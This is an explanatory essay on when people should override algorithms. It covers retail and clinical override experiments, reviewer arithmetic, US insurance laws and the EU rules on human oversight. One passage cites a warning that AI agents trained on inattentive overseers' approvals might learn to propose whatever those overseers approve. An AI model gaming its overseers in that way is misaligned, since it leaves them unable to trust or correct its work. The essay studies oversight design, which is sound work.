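Control engineers have long let simple software overrule complex software. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for machines such as aircraft. A complex controller normally runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody can verify it completely. When necessary, a small decision module switches control to a simple controller that engineers can verify.

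The decision module doesn't judge whether the complex controller is right. It only checks that the simple one could still recover from whatever happens next. Suppose a complex program drives a car at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller does nothing except brake at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

v² / (2b) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

If the module checks ten times a second and the car can accelerate by at most 3 metres per second squared, the car could travel about 2 metres before the next check and then need 41.2 metres to stop. So the module must switch to braking when an obstacle is about 43.2 metres away. The car then stops in time however bad the complex program is, provided that the brakes and sensors work as assumed and the obstacle doesn't move.

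Auto mode is structured similarly, but it can't give this kind of guarantee because its decision module is itself an unverified model. The refund gate comes closer because its rule is simple enough to check and its fallback is to leave the money where it is and ask the clerk. Such a fallback isn't always available. If an agent is halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, stopping may leave both copies unusable, and a gate that can only refuse the next step has no safe state to return to. The company would need a tested way to restore the old database before letting the agent begin.

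## Who should be able to override, and under what conditions?

If an organisation's staff make bad overrides on average, then instead of banning overrides it can limit how many each person makes, require a second signature, or allow them only from people with a good record. Retailers have run some of the clearest experiments on such arrangements, because they can allow overrides in some places, ignore them in others and compare the results.

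*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) describes Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment at the car-parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged slow-selling parts for removal from the shelves, and the buyers overrode it more than half the time. For 12 months, in a test of more than 30,000 products, the company carried out the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The stores that carried out the overrides were 5.77% less profitable than those that ignored them.

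For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The software forecast demand partly from a product's history, which a new part doesn't have. The buyers could ask their contacts at the manufacturers, who already supplied the same parts to car dealers for repairs under warranty. Most of the retailer's parts were older, so the losses on those outweighed the gains on the new ones. Banning overrides would have improved profits overall but also prevented the best overrides. The retailer could do better by letting buyers override the software only for new products, and ordinary code can check whether a product is new.

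### Two overrides per machine

In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a limit on the number of overrides. They ran a randomised experiment with 553 workers at a large Chinese retailer that manages more than 59,000 smart vending machines and 4,000 products. Software set how much of each product to stock. One group of workers could not override it, a second could do so freely, and a third could make at most two downward overrides per machine.

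| | Inventory | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two reductions per machine | −1.28% | no harm found |

Unrestricted overrides reduced stock, which saves money, but they also reduced sales. Workers with the limit achieved about two-thirds of the stock reduction without losing sales. Zhao and colleagues found that these workers were better at choosing which products to override, and checked this by estimating the effect of an override on only the products that workers changed, since an average over all products would include many that nobody changed.

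A limit on overrides can help even though it gives workers no new information. Suppose a worker doubts the recommendations for six products in a machine, and her chances of being right are 90%, 80%, 55%, 45%, 40% and 30%. If a good override gains $1 and a bad one loses $1, acting on all six doubts gains $0.80 on average, while acting on only the best two gains $1.40. A worker who knew these chances would act on the best three and gain $1.50 without any limit. The limit helps people who know which of their doubts are strongest but don't know when to stop. It wouldn't help someone who overrides at random, except by reducing the number of mistakes.

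The gains were largest for experienced workers, products with high incentives, and products whose sales were still growing. The last result matches the car-parts experiment. In a simulation, a policy tailored to each worker raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but the retailer has not tried that policy on real machines.

A limit of two overrides suits vending machines, where a wrong quantity means losing a few drinks. A fixed quota is much harder to defend when each mistake harms a different person. A clerk who finds three wrongly refused refunds in one morning should be able to correct all three.

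### Small adjustments, good records and second signatures

A company can also limit the size of an override. The experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) gave people a forecasting algorithm and let some of them adjust its forecasts. Those who could were more willing to use the algorithm, and their forecasts improved as a result. The size of the adjustment they were allowed didn't affect their willingness. In the shop, a clerk who may change a recommended refund by ten dollars might accept the system as readily as one who may change it by fifty, and she could do less damage.

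But this only improves decisions if people would otherwise refuse to use the algorithm. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) summarises a study in which adding a person to an automated decision process increased its uptake but lowered its accuracy. A company that can use the system without having to persuade anyone gains nothing from the extra uptake.

People may also accept a recommendation more readily if they contribute to it beforehand. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi reports a field experiment at a drinks vending machine business. Workers were reluctant to follow the algorithm's advice on which products to sell, but more willing when it used their sales forecasts. The algorithm could then weigh a worker's knowledge against the other data, whereas an override replaces the recommendation.

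The bail study indirectly supports reserving overrides for people with a good record, because judges who beat the algorithm in their earlier cases tended to do so again. But most people override too rarely for a company to judge them quickly. If 24 of a clerk's 40 overrides were right, her success rate is 60%, but the 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way, so she might still be wrong more often than right in the long run.

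When a clerk loses the right to override, the company also stops getting evidence about whether she has improved. It can avoid this by recording what she would have done and carrying out a random share of her overrides, as the car-parts retailer did by store. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used a similar design in an experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries, blocking some of the price changes that managers wanted to make.

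Requiring a second reviewer can make overrides rarer or more common, depending on whether both reviewers must agree to an override or either can make one alone. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Each reviewer would change half of its wrong recommendations and a tenth of its right ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement | Corrective overrides | Detrimental overrides | Right decisions |
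|---|---|---|---|
| System decides alone | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| One reviewer may override | 50 | 90 | 860 |
| Both reviewers must agree to override | 25 | 9 | 916 |
| Either reviewer may override | 75 | 171 | 804 |

With these figures, a single reviewer makes the system worse than the model alone. Requiring a second signature makes it better than the model alone but leaves three-quarters of the model's mistakes uncorrected. If a mistake could kill somebody and an unnecessary override only causes delay, the last row might be the best choice.

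Two colleagues looking at the same screen are unlikely to judge independently, so the real benefit is probably smaller. In Allegheny County, hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores, and they still resisted wrong scores more than right ones. But that study didn't measure whether the supervisors' approval improved the decisions.

### Dividing the cases

A company can also give people only some of the cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out how to do this for a fact-checking task. GPT-4o estimated the probability x that a statement was true, and the researchers corrected its estimates so that they were calibrated. If the system decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability

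max(x, 1 − x).

The researchers then measured V(x), the share of statements that people classified correctly after seeing the estimate x. The system should decide alone wherever max(x, 1 − x) is larger than V(x), and a person should decide otherwise. This measurement replaces the earlier threshold formula's assumption that reviewers catch the same share of errors in every case. It also requires no theory of why people err, because V(x) already reflects any bias or laziness.

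In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each assessed 30 statements. They had a link to Google and were paid for each right answer. When the model was completely unsure (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the model. But when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better to copy the model. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain than when it was unsure.

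A second stage, with new participants, compared five ways of dividing the work. The table adds the model's accuracy when it decided everything.

| Confident cases | Uncertain cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model's estimate | People without the estimate | 68.9% |
| People with the exact estimate | People with the exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People with a three-level signal | People with a three-level signal | 72.5% |
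| Model | Model | 73.3% |
| Model | People without the estimate | 74.7% |
| Model | People with the exact estimate | 74.9% |

Both arrangements that gave people the uncertain cases did better than the model alone, and showing people the estimate in those cases made almost no difference. Letting people override the model in confident cases lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and took much more of their time. Counting automated statements as zero, people spent an average of about 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the exact estimate and 20 seconds under the best arrangement.

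The participants gave too little weight to the model's estimate mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out for themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues, in which radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's information relative to their own and didn't allow for the overlap between the two. That study likewise concluded that cases should usually go either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

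The best division depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues used their curve for people to calculate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. People would still get a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before, and the combined accuracy would barely exceed the model's alone. The participants, members of the public checking claims from Wikipedia, knew few facts that a good model lacked. A buyer who has just spoken to a manufacturer, or a nurse who knows that a patient has stopped taking his pills, might remain useful for longer as models improve.

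### Withholding or splitting the advice

If wrong advice misleads people, the system could show only advice that is likely to be right. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians in nine American states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous lack of oxygen. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and each condition has its own treatment.

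The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, a model trained on hospital data gave a separate prediction for each condition. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw every prediction. The other half saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The researchers also hid some correct predictions, about 11% of those withheld, because no real system could identify every wrong prediction without error. The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

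| | Correct treatment decisions | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatments but did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians who read that the model had deferred left untreated 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when no AI was involved. They may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they all had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

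The researchers tested both AI arrangements against the cases without AI but not against each other, so the gain from 50% to 55% is less certain than the fall from 62% to 50%. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience may teach people what the message means, but the experienced clinicians were also more likely to be physicians, and the comparison was exploratory.

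The result matters for any gate that escalates, because the reviewer learns that the system didn't commit the case and may read this as a warning against the customer. The shop could reduce the problem by mixing some unmarked routine cases into her queue.

Another approach is to show advice only when the person is likely to be uncertain or wrong. Stanford University (2025) describes a hiring experiment with an algorithm designed this way. People who used it made more accurate decisions than those who used an ordinary predictive algorithm or no algorithm. Such a system needs data on people's mistakes as well as the model's, which a company could get from the reviewed samples it already needs for measuring overrides.

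Splitting advice into parts has worked less well. In their experiment on used-car prices, Mishra and colleagues expected the separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications to help people use the combined verdict better. With the separate verdicts, people followed right advice more often (74.7% of cases instead of 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). The harm came from cases where the separate verdicts agreed, in which people overrode 25.0% of wrong advice instead of 37.5%.

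Both parts came from the same model, GPT-5.1, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the parts only when they disagree and explaining what the disagreement implies about the system's reliability. This would work only if disagreement predicted mistakes, and in their experiment it did not, because they had fixed the system's accuracy at 75% whether or not the parts agreed. Even the best of their four groups was right only 66.9% of the time, so every group would have done better if it could not override the system.

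### Learning from overrides

Every override gives the company a case in which a person preferred something else, and the company may want to train the model on these cases. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, April 2026) proposes doing this with clinicians' overrides. Developers already train language models on people's choices between two answers. A clinician's override is similar, but she is an expert, her choice affects a real patient, and the clinic may later see how the patient fared.

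The proposal sorts overrides by their cause, because each cause calls for a different change.

| Cause of the override | What the system should learn |
|---|---|
| The clinician knows something that isn't in the record | Collect that information |
| She has the same facts but judges them differently | Revise the recommendation |
| She agrees but has no time or staff today | Nothing about the recommendation |
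| A local protocol requires something else | Take the protocol into account |
| She lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out | Offer her support, and keep recommending it |

The last row addresses what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. In their example, 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians refuse to start patients on a recommended heart drug because they have never prescribed it on their own. A system that simply counted votes would stop recommending a drug that helps patients.

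They therefore weight each choice by the clinician's capability κ, a number from 0 to 1 that can differ between areas of medicine. If R is the value of an action, the model of an override is

P(clinician prefers a′ to r) = σ(β · [R(a′) − R(r)]), with β = β₀ + β₁κ,

where r is the recommendation, a′ is her alternative, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. (The full version also lets R depend on the patient's condition and the payment contract.) For a hypothetical calculation, let the alternative be better by one unit, with β₀ = 0.2 and β₁ = 2. An expert with κ = 0.9 would then choose it 88% of the time, and a beginner with κ = 0.1 only 60% of the time. The expert's override is therefore much stronger evidence that the alternative is better.

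The main objection to learning from overrides is that many of them are mistakes. When Kenyan clinical officers refused the advice in red alerts, the reviewing panel usually thought the advice was sound. If the panel was right, training on those refusals as corrections would teach the model about 12 wrong lessons for each right one. Weighting overrides by the clinician's capability helps only if the system can measure capability. Clinicians don't label their overrides "I was unsure how to do this", so the system has to infer the cause from patterns. If it took agreement with its own recommendations as a sign of skill, it would learn most from the clinicians who already agree with it.

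Outcomes could settle some of these cases, but the clinic sees only what happened after the action the clinician chose. Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, developed the proposal while running a system in real clinics. They have not yet reported tests of its predictions. Until then, a company can use overrides more cautiously, as a list of cases for an expert to re-examine before anyone trains on them.

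Acceptances can mislead as well. One of the proposal's fictional clinicians accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, so her approval is almost no evidence that a recommendation is good. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of a loop in which developers train agents on feedback from overseers whose attention has already declined. The next version might then learn to propose whatever inattentive overseers approve.

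### Software may approve, but only a person may refuse

The shop's first gate could pay a refund but never refuse one, since it sent everything else to the clerk. A one-way gate like this makes sense when one kind of mistake costs much more than the other. Suppose a health insurer pays 40 dollars for a review. Wrongly approving a scan costs 500 dollars, and wrongly denying one does 20,000 dollars' worth of harm to the patient. With a perfect reviewer, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 1 − 40/500 = 0.92 for approving without review and 1 − 40/20,000 = 0.998 for denying without review. A one-way gate allows no denials without review. This also protects patients if the insurer counts only its own costs, since it may then see a wrong denial as a saving.

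Several American states have put this asymmetry into law. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars a health plan's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision, after considering the patient's history and the requesting provider's recommendation. Texas Senate Bill 815, passed in 2025, forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity and to exercise independent judgment.

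The Arizona rule still allows software to recommend a denial, as long as the director doesn't rely on the recommendation alone. The Texas law is worded differently, and an insurer there would have more trouble defending a denial that began as a model's recommendation, because the model arguably made part of the decision.

Requiring a person's signature doesn't guarantee that the person reviews the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor formally made every denial, but software flagged mismatches between diagnoses and a list of accepted tests and treatments, and doctors could sign off on them in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anybody care, because it took place after treatment. A law that names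 who must decide also needs a way to check that the person has read the case.

One-way gates can also point the other way. For example, software could refuse a bank transfer to a new recipient, but only a person could approve it. The direction should depend on which mistake is harder to undo, and it can differ between actions in the same company.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

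These words would make a quota like the one for vending machines hard to justify in a high-risk use. A recruiter who had used up her two overrides could no longer disregard the system for the next applicant. The duty to allow reversal also affects the software around the model. An override button is little help if the system has already sent the rejection letter, so the company should either delay sending decisions or have a working procedure for withdrawing them.

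Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not achieve much, since the physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors even after a 20-hour course on language models. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers, although the system's design and the setting in which people use it both cause the bias. It also argues that authorities would find the awareness requirement hard to enforce. Before the Act passed, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) proposed that Article 14 acknowledge how often people can't judge the quality of an algorithm's recommendations.

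The Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it will apply from December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products, the same dates as for the logging duties.

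An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Since May 2018, its Article 22 has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The GDPR allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

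Article 22 does not distinguish between a language model and a fixed rule. A rule that refuses a loan because the applicant's income is below a threshold is as automated as a model that recommends refusal.

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed lenders' ability to argue that the article didn't apply because an employee made the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score, an estimate of how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA said that it only calculated scores and the lender decided. The referring court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

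The court was concerned that counting only the lender's step as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender didn't have one, and SCHUFA, which did, wouldn't owe her one under the rules on automated decisions. The same gap could arise when a company buys a model's recommendations from a provider and follows nearly all of them. The ruling concerned a score that passed from one company to another, so it doesn't directly settle the case of a clerk who reviews her own employer's model. That case depends on whether the clerk has a real part in the decision.

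The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a person reviewing an automated decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and that a token gesture is not enough. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

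### Does a reviewer who almost never overrides count?

Critics see a very low override rate as a sign that the reviewer is there for show. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that most research finds people unable to provide the protection that oversight policies promise. Requiring a reviewer anyway can do harm, because it makes governments more comfortable adopting faulty algorithms and lets vendors escape some of the blame. The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, lists several wrong assumptions about oversight, including that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it and that operators have the authority and means to override the system.

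Reviewers may also get worse over time. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when she has to step in. They recommend rotating reviewers, maintaining their skill at the underlying task and adding pauses at important decisions.

The other side also has a good argument, which is that Article 14 requires that people be able to override but sets no rate at which they must. If a model is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would override it in only one case in 100. A manager who demanded more overrides as proof that the reviewer was paying attention would get harmful ones. A rare override can also matter a great deal, and the customer has a named person who can hear her objection and reverse the result.

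The override rate can't settle the dispute, because it counts overrides that correct a mistake together with overrides that introduce one. A bank that wants to know whether a loan officer catches a model's mistakes could plant wrong recommendations in her queue, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. If she misses all ten typical planted errors, the bank can be about 95% confident that she catches fewer than 26% of such errors, because an officer who caught 26% would miss all ten only about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

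Planted errors need to resemble real ones, and the system must keep them from taking effect if the reviewer approves them. The bank should also check how long she spends on each case, whether she sees more than the model saw, and what happened to the last person who disagreed with the model. IESE Business School reports that managers at the fashion chain Zara overrode the pricing software more often when they had too many recommendations to check, so a high override rate can also come from overload. When Zara made the feedback on their revenue easier to interpret, the managers who had overridden the software most began to follow it more.
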